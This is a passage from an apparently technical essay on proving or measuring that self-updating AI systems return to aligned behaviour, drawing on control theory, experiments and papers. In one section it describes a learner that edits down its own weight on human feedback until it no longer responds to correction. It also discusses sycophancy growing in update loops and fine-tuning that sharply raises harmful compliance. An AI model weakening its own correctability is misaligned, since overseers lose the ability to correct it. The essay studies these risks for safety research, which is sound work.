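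Certifying smaller systems is now fairly routine. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), for instance, used dReal to certify a controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables.

### Updating a controller without losing its certificate

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) covers a network whose weights change. The method starts from a simple backup controller with a known Lyapunov function V and adds a network whose output is initially zero, so the combined controller starts out identical to the backup. Training changes the network's weights θ but not V. After every update, V must still fall at each state by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease that the backup guarantees. Very close to the equilibrium, the backup acts alone.

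Each round of training proposes a step in the weights. The method replaces it with the closest permitted combination of recent proposals. It estimates which steps are permitted from the measured effects of those proposals on the safety conditions, plus a margin that grows with the square of the step's length. If the new weights still violate a condition, it raises the margin and tries again. Taking no step is always permitted, so if the first policy is safe, every later one is too.

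Keeping one V for all the policies also ensures that the physical system returns even if the weights change at every step. Without a shared V, alternating between two stable controllers can make deviations grow, as happened with the alternating matrices in the section on the Jacobian.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a two-variable system, training the controller to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The learned controller moved towards the expert but kept the region from which the backup could reach the target, while the expert had lost much of that region. The theory requires the conditions to hold at every state in the region, but in practice they check a chosen set of scenarios and estimate the margin from samples. The experiment therefore supports the method but does not certify the controller.

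Even a perfect version of the method would not certify that the weights return to a good policy. Suppose a system x → θx has a single weight θ, with V = x². The good policy is θ = 0.5, and updates are permitted as long as they keep θ between −0.9 and 0.9. If flawed training adds 0.1 per round, θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and stops there. Under every policy along the way, x returns to zero, but θ never returns to 0.5, because the projection only keeps θ in the permitted range and nothing moves it back towards the good policy.

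Cao and colleagues also prove that training steadily reduces the loss. In their experiment, a lower loss meant closer imitation of the harmful expert.

### When the weights are the state

The exact encoding of neurons still works if the weights become variables, but the program becomes much larger. The small controller with two layers of five neurons has 51 weights and biases. If it retrained itself on its 62,500 examples, each example would need its own variables for the ten neurons' outputs. Encoding a single training step over the whole set would take 625,000 of these variables, plus more for the gradients.

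Listing the regions of V also fails, in this case because there are too many of them. Yarbrough and colleagues design V so that the boundary where each first-layer neuron switches on or off passes through the equilibrium. For V to be positive in every direction around an equilibrium in 51 dimensions, that layer needs at least 51 independent neurons, which divide the space into at least 2⁵¹ regions, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of state variables, which is why a controller with 12,930 weights was manageable when the state had only four.

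In continuous time, bounding methods must bound the product of V's gradient and the system's motion, which Li and colleagues found hard to do tightly in six dimensions. A repeated map avoids this product, because the methods only need to compare V(G(x)) with V(x). But if G is a training run, the bounds have to pass through every gradient step, and they can loosen at each one.

The learning half of these methods carries over better to self-modifying AI. Zubov's equation for repeated maps uses only states and their successors, so one could train W on a record of versions and the versions they produced. One could also search for counterexamples by running the loop, though each test would take one round of self-updating. This would estimate the basin without proving anything about the states between the samples.

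Projection carries over best to self-modifying models because the size of its optimisation problem depends on the number of stored proposals and safety conditions, not the number of weights. It could keep a self-update loop inside a certified region of weight space if such a region were known and the safety conditions stayed fixed while the model changed. The conditions would not stay fixed in the loop where a flattering model grades its own drafts, because each new version would apply its own standard.

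## What these methods would need from a space of neural policies

The certificates for robot arms use a few agreed variables. A self-update loop moves through a policy space, the set of all policies (rules from inputs to actions) that a class of neural networks can express. Before any of the methods can certify a radius in this space, someone has to choose coordinates, find a manageable state, and show that the same rule governs every round.

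### One behaviour, many weights

Reordering hidden units leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so a layer of d units has d! equivalent orderings. With ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d free scaling factors for such a layer and notes that sigmoid and tanh units do not allow this rescaling.

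A ReLU network with four layers of 64 units, the shape of the arm controller in the previous section, has 256 of these factors. A good network of this shape lies on a 256-dimensional surface of equally good ones, so the good equilibrium is a set instead of a point. If the update map leaves every network on the surface unchanged, a deviation along the surface neither shrinks nor grows, and the Jacobian has at least 256 eigenvalues equal to one. In a transformer, one can also multiply an attention head's query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in its key weights (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). With 64-dimensional keys, this adds 4,096 eigenvalues of one for each head.

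The spectral-radius test then gives exactly one, the borderline case it cannot settle. A contraction in weight space is also impossible, because a contraction has only one equilibrium. Lyapunov's method still works if V is zero on the whole set of good networks.

A network with a single hidden unit shows what else can go wrong. For positive inputs it multiplies the input by uv, where u > 0 is the incoming weight and v the outgoing one. Suppose the correct slope is 1, and each round takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the error ½(uv − 1)²:

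u → u − 0.1v(uv − 1), v → v − 0.1u(uv − 1).

Every point on the curve uv = 1 is an equilibrium. At each point, the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction of the curve, and its other eigenvalue is 1 − 0.1(u² + v²). This second eigenvalue is 0.8 at (1, 1) and about −1.5 at (5, 0.2). The networks at these two points compute the same function, but small errors in the slope shrink near (1, 1) and grow near (5, 0.2).

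The next table follows three networks that all start with a slope of 1.1.

| u | v | Distance to the nearest correct weights | Slope after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.049 | 1.049 | 0.069 | 1.078 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 1.009 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.850 |

The third network starts closest to a correct one and is the only one that gets worse. Its slope overshoots by more each round, reaching about 5 and then −3, before the loop settles at a different point on the curve with u near 3.6. The loop returns to the correct behaviour, but some of the versions people would use in between are very bad.

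Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favors some rescaled copies over others. With a penalty of 0.01(u² + v²)/2, only one equilibrium with positive u remains, at u = v. The eigenvalue along the former curve of equilibria drops from 1 to 0.998, so a deviation in that direction takes about 350 rounds to halve. In larger networks, each reordered copy remains a separate equilibrium even with weight decay.

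Another remedy is to count all equivalent networks as one state. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that local analysis belongs in the smaller space that results, because moving in some directions in weight space does not change the function. In a self-update loop, treating equivalent networks as one state works only if their successors are also equivalent. Gradient descent meets this condition for reorderings but not for rescalings, where the table shows three networks with the same behaviour whose successors behave differently. Zhao and colleagues describe training methods that avoid the problem, including natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's output distribution. Even natural gradient descent is only approximately invariant when its steps have finite size.

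### Weight distance and behavioural distance

The loop changes a network's weights, but people care about its behaviour, so a useful radius has to relate distance in weights to difference in behaviour. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, show that rescaling can make the weight distance between two networks arbitrarily large without changing the difference between their outputs. They replace the individual weights with the products of weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling does not change. If corresponding weights in the two networks have the same sign, their outputs differ by at most the total difference between these products, multiplied by the largest input coordinate or 1, whichever is larger. For the one-unit network, the only product is the slope uv,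 so the measure is exact. The theorem covers many image networks but excludes attention, and therefore most language models.

Distance to the set of good weights does not solve the problem either. The weights (100, 0.02) are only about 0.01 from the correct weights (100, 0.01), but they give a slope of 2, twice the correct slope. A certified radius in weights therefore limits behaviour only if the size of the weights is also limited.

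Conversely, similar behaviour does not imply similar weights, even when one compares the closest equivalent copies of two networks. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) constructs network functions that converge uniformly to zero while every set of weights that produces them grows without bound. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) examines the same failure for ReLU networks and proposes comparing the functions' gradients as well as their values. A model can therefore pass every behavioural comparison with a good model while its weights, which the next update will change, are far from the good model's.

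Petersen and colleagues also raise a doubt about whether the equilibrium exists. Schauder's theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a compact, convex set into itself has a fixed point. The set of functions that a fixed network architecture can express is not convex for any activation function in common use, so the theorem does not apply to it. Usually the set also has missing limit points. For example, a network with two tanh units can compute

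n · (tanh(x + 1/n) − tanh(x)).

As n grows, this approaches 1 − tanh²(x), a smooth hump that no network with two tanh units computes exactly. A loop trained to match the hump could improve forever while its weights went to infinity. Its behaviour would converge but its state would not, so a proof about the state would have no equilibrium to start from. Keeping the weights bounded removes this particular problem, but the loop then stops slightly short of the target.

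### A summary that predicts its own future

Sum-of-squares programs and verified neural certificates both need a state with few variables. As the first section explained, the current value of a summary has to determine its next value. No practical summary of a large model will do this exactly, but Lyapunov's method can tolerate an error. Suppose V depends only on the summary, and for every full state in some region

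V(next) ≤ (1 − η)V + w.

Here η is the fraction of V that a round removes, and w covers everything that the summary leaves out. If V is at most c, the next value is at most (1 − η)c + w, which is no more than c as long as w ≤ ηc. The loop then cannot leave the set V ≤ c, provided the region contains that set. Applying the inequality t times gives

V(t) ≤ (1 − η)ᵗ V(0) + w/η,

so V eventually settles at or below w/η, apart from an amount that shrinks towards zero.

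Let V be the share of a model's answers that flatter the user. Suppose each round removes 20% of the flattery and the omitted details add at most 3 percentage points, so η = 0.2 and w = 0.03. If a model starts at 50%, V is at most 43% after one round and 37.4% after two, and this upper bound approaches 15%. If the inequality is known to hold only up to V = 0.6, a model that starts at or below 60% stays there for any w up to 0.12. At w = 0.12, however, V could stay at 60% forever, so this kind of proof shows that the loop stays near the good equilibrium but not that it gets there.

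The value of w must cover the worst full state that shares a given summary. A lab that fits the inequality to its past rounds learns the error only for the states it visited. If those rounds all had w below 0.03 but some unvisited combination of data and weights gives 0.13, the bound for V ≤ 0.6 no longer holds.

The one-unit network shows how a summary can be good enough to bound the future without predicting it. Its slope does not determine its next slope. But a small error in the slope shrinks by roughly 20% or more in every round for which u² + v² is between 2 and 18, whatever the exact weights are. To use this, one needs a reason to believe that u² + v² stays in that range. The quantity D = u² − v² supplies one. Each round multiplies D by 1 − 0.01(uv − 1)², so it barely changes when the slope is nearly right, and

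u² + v² = √(D² + 4(uv)²).

The current slope and D are therefore enough to determine the next slope and D. In this tiny case, that replaces two variables with two others. Zhao and colleagues report a similar quantity for each neuron in larger networks with ReLU-like units, the difference between its squared incoming and outgoing weights. This quantity stays constant when training steps are infinitely small, and testing the network's outputs cannot reveal it.

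Language models offer a less tidy example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes picked up the obsession. A summary of the training data's visible content would have missed it. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. If so, two labs with the same teacher and data could have different update maps, depending on how they fine-tune.

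Some evidence suggests that a small state might exist. *Persona vectors* are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them for four traits at different points in pretraining and found that early ones could still steer the finished model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Directions that last this long would make convenient coordinates for that state. The result provides no information yet about η or w, because it does not measure how well a trait's strength in one version predicts its strength in the next.

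### Edits without derivatives

The Jacobian requires G to be smooth near the equilibrium, and the two contraction radii also require a limit on how fast G's derivatives change. A loop that edits prompts or code has no derivatives. It also has jumps, because a candidate just above the acceptance threshold becomes the next version, while one just below it is discarded.

Local stability is trivial for prompt loops. If we measure the distance between two prompts by the number of characters we must change to turn one into the other, different prompts are at least 1 apart. The only start closer than 1 to an equilibrium is then the equilibrium itself, and a loop that starts there stays there. Every equilibrium of every prompt loop therefore meets the definition of attracting, with δ = 1.

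Lyapunov's method doesn't need derivatives, and an acceptance test can supply something close to a V. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. Let R be the agent's average reward over its users' tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Z be its current failure rate. A candidate edit adds L to R through tasks that fail now, and it changes the reward on tasks that succeed now by at most δ on average. The total gain is then at least

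L − (1 − Z)δ.

With Z = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, any edit with L above 0.03 is an improvement. The acceptance rule also subtracts a margin for errors in the test scores. If every accepted edit raises R by at least 0.02 and the agent starts at R = 0.6, the loop can accept at most 20 edits, because R cannot exceed 1.

So 1 − R falls with every accepted edit, but the loop can stop wherever no edit passes the test. Cai and colleagues encountered this in an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. They generated 288 candidate edits, 96 by each of three methods. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the target, though with wide error margins. The acceptance rule, using 48 validation tasks for each context, approved 2. Further runs of one rejected candidate showed that it would have raised the reward on the audit tasks by at least 0.055.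 Where such a loop stops depends partly on how many tests the developer can run.

Training runs have derivatives when the activation functions are smooth, but these can be enormous. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that tiny changes early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs to different minima, and that this effect faded quickly as training went on. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern with an early perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. If a difference that small grows to even 0.1, training has multiplied it by a million, whereas the contraction bounds need a factor below one.

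This suggests that fine-tuning the previous version is more likely to be a contraction than training each version from scratch, because it can avoid the early, sensitive phase. Networks in different minima may also behave alike, so retraining could still be a contraction in behaviour even when the weights differ greatly. Mofakhami and colleagues proved this kind of contraction for idealised retraining.

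### When the loop rewrites its own rules

If a system can change its own update rules, the map G can stay fixed only if the state includes those rules, which makes the state much larger. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) lists five things such a system can change: its learning algorithm, the set of functions it can represent, its architecture, the computing machinery it runs on, and the procedure that approves edits.

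A finite example from Cai and colleagues shows why measurements from the first round are not enough. Two agents face four equally likely tasks, and both start by solving only the fourth. They have the same language model, tests and first edit, which lets them solve the first task too and raises their reward from 0.25 to 0.5. The next edit lets one agent solve the second task, but for the other agent, neither this edit nor any later one changes anything. The agents are identical until the second round, so no first-round measurement can distinguish them.

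In this construction, the unlucky agent only stops improving, but without an acceptance test its second edit could be harmful. The theorem puts no limit on the effect of later edits, which is the discrete version of leaving k unlimited in x → 0.5x + kx³. Limiting how far the rule can change would restore guarantees, much as the limit M on the Jacobian's rate of change did for smooth maps.

Systems that grow raise a further difficulty, because a polynomial V in the weights of a 1,000-weight network is undefined for a network with 1,001. The sum-of-squares matrices, already unmanageable at that size, would also grow with the system. Wang and colleagues prove when a self-modifying learner is still guaranteed to come close to the best function available to it, given enough data and whatever the data look like. The guarantee holds if and only if the union of all the function families the learner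 could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way.

Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. Suppose a system separates yes from no by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit to its current data. The VC dimension is d + 1 at degree d, but the union over all degrees has infinite VC dimension. Each edit can improve the system's own measure of progress while moving the system further from the conditions under which it can learn from its data. Wang and colleagues call this the utility–learning tension.

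The remedy from Wang and colleagues is to accept a new version only if it beats the old one by a margin on validation data and stays within a family whose capacity was fixed in advance. Both tests have to survive the system's own edits, so the part of the system that applies them must either never change or change only in ways that preserve the same capacity limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the regress this creates.

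Bounded capacity is a much weaker property than a basin. It implies that the learner can find a function that does well on the data, but a flattering policy may do well on data that reward flattery. The theorem also assumes a fixed data distribution, while a self-update loop often changes the distribution it learns from. For a stability proof, the condition is still a reason to fix, before the loop starts, a set of systems that the loop is not allowed to leave.

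### Small risks over many rounds

The certificates so far mostly cover loops in which each state has one successor, or in which disturbances have a known maximum. Training on random samples meets neither condition. Suppose that in each round, a system still inside its basin has a 0.001 chance of leaving it. The chance that it leaves at some point is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% over 100 rounds, and 63% over 1,000. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 rounds, the chance per round can be at most about 0.00001.

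Choosing w large enough to cover every possible outcome is impractical for a language model that writes its own prompt, unless the sampling method excludes unlikely words, because the model otherwise gives every text some positive probability. It is more practical to ask how likely the loop is to stay in the basin for a stated number of rounds. Cai and colleagues do this for their acceptance test by adding up the chances of a wrong decision in each round. The sum is an upper bound on the chance of any wrong decision, even if the errors in different rounds are related.

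A Lyapunov function can give a similar limit. Suppose that V never falls below zero, and that inside the set V ≤ c its expected value rises by at most w per round. The chance of leaving the set within T rounds is then at most

(V(0) + wT)/c.

With V(0) = 0.01, w = 0.00001, T = 1,000 and c = 1, the bound is 2%. It grows with T, so a developer would have to renew the certificate periodically using a new measurement of V, which works only if that measurement is sound.

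### A V that people can measure

A proof about V helps only if V includes the deviation that matters, and Gillen's objection was that early tests miss some of the most dangerous faults. Suppose the measured V can fall short of the true V by up to b. If the measured V settles at 0.15, the true V could be as high as 0.15 + b. The tests that miss the fault cannot establish b, so it has to come from another source.

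Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that the most important missing variable is how strongly a system still responds to correction. They imagine a learner that weights both task reward and human feedback, and gradually edits the weight on feedback towards zero. It still performs well and its update procedure still runs, but the same amount of feedback changes it less and less.

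One can turn this into a two-variable loop. Let d be a fault and q the fraction of it that feedback removes in a round, with q halving each time:

(d, q) → ((1 − q)d, 0.5q).

From d = 1 and q = 0.5, the fault d falls to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.328, then levels off at about 0.289. A developer who plots d sees it improve in every round, but by the tenth round feedback removes less than 0.1% of any fault, old or new. Every state with q = 0 is an equilibrium, however large d is, so a function V that depends only on d cannot prove that the system returns to a good equilibrium.

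Wang and colleagues propose measuring q directly by giving the system a fixed batch of corrections and checking how much its behaviour changes, including on cases outside the batch. This measurement seems more promising as part of V than another behavioural score, because it tests the mechanism that the return depends on. They support the proposal with a small synthetic study in which visible competence stays nearly the same while the response to correction weakens. They do not claim to have validated it on deployed systems. A model that accepts corrections about arithmetic may also still resist corrections to its goals.

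### What undecidability rules out

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no amount of work on these requirements would suffice for a truly general system. He models self-modification as a computable rule that turns one program into the next. His main theorem is that if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, then no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the next step preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute.

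The theorem looks sound, but he draws too much from it. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. Here is a counterexample. Call a program safe if it prints a number no greater than 10 on every input. Each new version runs the old one on input 0, obtains a number n, and then always prints

- n + 1, if n is 8 or less,
- 0, if n is 9,
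- 99, if n is 10 or more.

A program that always prints 10 is safe now and unsafe after one step, so this rule meets the theorem's conditions. Therefore, no algorithm can predict the rule's effect on every program. But if a loop starts with a program that always prints 0, the output goes up by one at each step until it reaches 9, then returns to 0 and repeats forever. A one-line proof shows that this loop is always safe, even though it never stops changing.

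Like the undecidability results for polynomial systems, the theorem rules out only a fully general verifier. Certificates could still exist for a class of loops designed to make proofs possible. For example, a system might accept only edits that come with a proof that the successor stays in a certified region and applies the same check to its own edits. Checking a given proof is a routine computation. Such a system would reject some harmless edits because nobody could prove them harmless, and Gumbau Mezquita expects any practical scheme to make this sort of sacrifice. He also says that his result does not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe, and that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed, finite structure. Exhaustive search is of little practical use, however, because a network with 12,930 weights of 32 bits each has 2⁴¹³⁷⁶⁰ possible states.

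Long proofs are also becoming easier to find and check, since AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs that run to millions of lines. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its hypotheses. In the flattery example, it could confirm that V settles at or below 15% if η is 0.2 and w is never more than 0.03. It could not confirm that w stays within that limit in a particular lab, because that depends on every model, dataset and staff decision that the summary leaves out.

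## Estimating the basin by running the loop

One can estimate the basin without a proof by pushing the system a known distance from its equilibrium, running the loop and recording whether it returns. This needs no formula for the update map G and no short list of variables, so it works for prompts, weights and whole pipelines. The share of randomly chosen starts that return is called the basin stability. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to draw starts at random, follow each one and count those that return.

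### What a count of returns proves

Suppose a fraction p of starts fails to return. Then N independent starts all return with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For large N this is about 3/N, because ln 20 is about 3. So if all 300 of 300 starts return, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of starts fail. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

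The number of dimensions does not appear in these formulas, so a model with a billion weights needs no more test runs than the one-variable example map. But the limit holds only if the runs are independent, and only for starts drawn the same way as the tested ones. The method also breaks down for riddled basins, where failing starts lie arbitrarily close to every returning one, so a rounding error can change the outcome.

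### Why random directions overstate the safe distance

Suppose the basin's edge is a flat wall at distance r from the equilibrium, in a space of d dimensions. A push of length s in a random direction spreads over all d coordinates, so it moves the system only about s/√d towards the wall and typically reaches it when s is about r√d. With 10,000 dimensions that is 100r, so random tests overstate the safe distance about a hundredfold. For a model with seven billion weights, the factor would be about 84,000.

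Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for image classifiers, where the edge is the boundary at which the predicted label changes. Their theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat; with 10,000 dimensions, its radius of curvature must be at least 50,000r, where r is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. If the basin were a ball centered on the equilibrium, the edge would be at distance r in every direction and random tests would be accurate. The theorem's estimates matched real image networks well, but nobody has checked how flat the basin edges of self-update loops are.

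Running more random tests barely helps to find the nearest edge of the basin. Suppose that edge is a flat wall at distance r from the equilibrium, in a space of 10,000 dimensions. About one in 800 random starts at distance 33r lies beyond the wall, and about one in a million at 21r. At 2r, where the system can already fail, the share is below one in 10⁶⁰⁰.

Searching for the worst direction gives a better estimate than sampling directions at random, and even a partial search helps. Fawzi and colleagues show that the shortest distance to the boundary within a random m-dimensional subspace is about r√(d/m), where r is the distance in the worst direction and d is the total number of dimensions. Searching 100 of the 10,000 dimensions would reduce the overestimate from a hundredfold to tenfold.

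Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving the weights of language models with seven or eight billion parameters in random directions and in worst directions. Along random directions, scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left safety intact at a noise scale of 0.01. Forty-four successes without a failure are enough to show this. To find a worst direction, they took gradient steps that raised the loss and rescaled the perturbation to a fixed length after each step. Along the directions they found, every ability was gone at the smallest distance they tried.

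They did not run a loop, and each trial in such a search would take many rounds of updating if they had. A method that takes less computation begins with any starting point from which the loop fails to return. One tests the point halfway between it and the equilibrium, keeps the half whose ends have different outcomes, and repeats. Ten runs locate an edge of the basin to within a thousandth of the original distance. One can then tilt the direction slightly and keep the change if the loop now fails from closer in. But a search that finds no failures does not prove a lower limit on r.

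### When to stop a run

A loop that converges usually gets ever closer to its equilibrium without reaching it. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) notes that the return to an attractor typically takes infinitely long, and it uses finite-time basin stability, the share of starting points that return within a set time.

Any cut-off can mislead near the edge. In the example map, the edge is at 0.707. If one run starts a millionth below it and another starts a millionth above, each run's distance from the edge roughly doubles each round. After ten rounds both are still within about 0.001 of the edge, even though the first will return to zero and the second never will. A slow loop can also look stationary.

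If a small region around the equilibrium is certified, meaning that every start inside it is proven to return, a simulation only has to run until it enters that region. For the example map, a contraction argument certifies every state within 0.408 of zero. A run that starts at 0.7 comes within that distance in the sixth round, and the proof covers all later rounds. Simulation can therefore extend the certificate to starts outside the region, one at a time, as long as noise doesn't later push the system back out.

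### Fifty-four runs from an empty prompt

Stroganov's experiment is the closest so far to this method for language models that edit their own instructions. Stroganov tested six models in three modes. In freedom mode they had no assigned goal, in happiness mode they were to make themselves happier, and in improvement mode they were to become better in whatever sense they chose. Each model ran three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs. Runs normally ended after 20 committed prompts, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

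| Model | Runs that declared convergence | Drafts rejected | Audit: new prompt better / old better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not audited |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

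The task affected convergence, but less than the model did. Convergence was most common in freedom mode (15 of 18 runs), followed by happiness (9) and improvement (7). Grok-4 converged in all six freedom and happiness runs but in none of its three improvement runs, which a technical limit cut off after 18 or 19 prompts.

A model declaring convergence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model chooses when to end the loop. Stroganov does not report restarting any loop from its final prompt to see whether the model would keep that prompt. Each task also gives a different update map, so even the Claude models have only three runs per map, and three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

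The audit tested whether the changes in improvement mode were real improvements. Stroganov took questions that the models had used to test their own drafts and generated new answers under the old and the new prompt. The same model, running on the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

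Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4o's choice in all 20 comparisons. Its behaviour may have reached an equilibrium while the wording of its prompts kept changing. But a judge that always picks by position would produce the same result, so the audit cannot rule out a poor judge. GPT-5.1 more often preferred the answer from the prompt it had just replaced, so by its own judgement its revisions often made the answers worse.

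The Claude models did better mainly because of their first commits. Of their six later comparisons, two came out better, two came out worse and two showed no clear difference. Across all the audited models, the first self-written prompt beat the empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Stroganov also searched 631 notes in which the models justified their decisions and found no mention that a test result might be due to chance.

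The models' stated values were more stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were already in the first prompts the models wrote. Helpfulness fell just short of this standard because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's nine runs. None of the 134 prompts from freedom mode contained vocabulary of domination, deception or power-seeking. But Stroganov also tracked groups of words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one group disappeared between one prompt and the next. These results cover only what the prompts contain, which may differ from how the models behave.

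To look for attractors, Stroganov recorded which of 14 groups of value words each final prompt contained. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models, a modest difference but very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Average overlap between runs was 0.77 for GPT-5.1 but only 0.28 for Sonnet's happiness runs, even though Sonnet declared convergence in all of them. A model can therefore declare convergence in every run and still produce final prompts with different values. However, one of those Sonnet prompts had only eight words, and such short prompts leave little to compare.

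Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without running the loop. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. The endpoints therefore seem to depend largely on the weights, which this loop cannot change.

Every run began from the same empty prompt, so the overlap measures how repeatable the endpoint is, but not how far away the loop can start and still return. Measuring that would require starting the same loop from other prompts, such as one that tells the model to flatter its users.

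### Experiments that do vary the start

Several well-known experiments move a model away from its trained state, but most do not let it update itself afterwards. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations to the weights of four open models and counted how often each perturbed model complied with harmful requests. Small perturbations left safety at its original level, but larger ones made it fall abruptly. They called the safe region a "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025) later defined this formally as the set of perturbations, along two random directions, that keep harmful compliance below a threshold.

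The safety basin contains the weights at which a model is safe now, whether or not any later process would restore it. It is not a basin of attraction, because a perturbed model might recover from outside it over several rounds of self-correction, or drift away after starting inside.

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, which raised its compliance with 520 harmful requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones prevented the damage. These were single fine-tuning runs on outside data rather than a loop. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) repairs a fine-tuned model's safety once and then measures its safety basin by perturbing the model along random directions, so it doesn't run a loop either.

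Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, came closer to asking where a model returns to. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but deteriorated faster during the bad training and ended up worse. Ji and colleagues call this "elasticity" and explain it as a pull back towards behaviour learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The effect was stronger in larger models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this explanation.

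If such a pull also acted in self-update loops, it would narrow the basin around aligned behaviour. The experiment doesn't test this, because its second stage is one round of training on bad examples that the researchers supplied. Those examples push a model towards bad behaviour by themselves, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall comes from pretraining.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran a loop that started from altered models. They gave a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and a mystical tone they called "bliss", then trained each new version on the previous version's output. In most of their settings, every round restarted from the original model, so only the data carried the trait forward.

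With this design, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, the trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 trials. With enough data, bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Roe and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is if the worry is that faults will keep growing. But a trait that persists has not been corrected. It resembles the lines of equilibria in earlier sections, which are stable but not attracting. The models also weren't instructed to look for faults, so the experiment does not test the claim that a nearly aligned system would remove them.

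The traits grew reliably in a different setting, where each round continued from the previous version's weights and trained the model to prefer that version's answers over the original model's. Starting each round from the original model mostly prevented the growth. The same planted fault can therefore grow or not depending on how the loop is built.

Whether a trait grew also depended on chance. Roe and colleagues took cases in which a trait had grown and repeated them from the same planted model with new random seeds. Sycophancy grew again in 5 of 10 repeats, and superstitious optimism in none. A single run from each start would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of the basin.

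*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) also ran a loop for ten generations, starting from two kinds of text. Comparing the two can show that the starting point matters but cannot locate the edge of the basin.

### An experiment that would measure a basin

A good first step would be to test the method on a loop whose edge is already known. In Hwang and Hwang's theory of training on majority answers, the edge is at a starting probability of 23.5% for the leading answer, given ten options and an exploration strength of 0.2. One could prepare copies of a small model that start at 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, with the other nine options equally likely, then run the loop and see which copies commit to the leading answer. The predicted edge would need adjusting for the number of samples in each training group. If the measured edge were far from the adjusted prediction, there would be little reason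 to trust the method on a loop whose edge is unknown.

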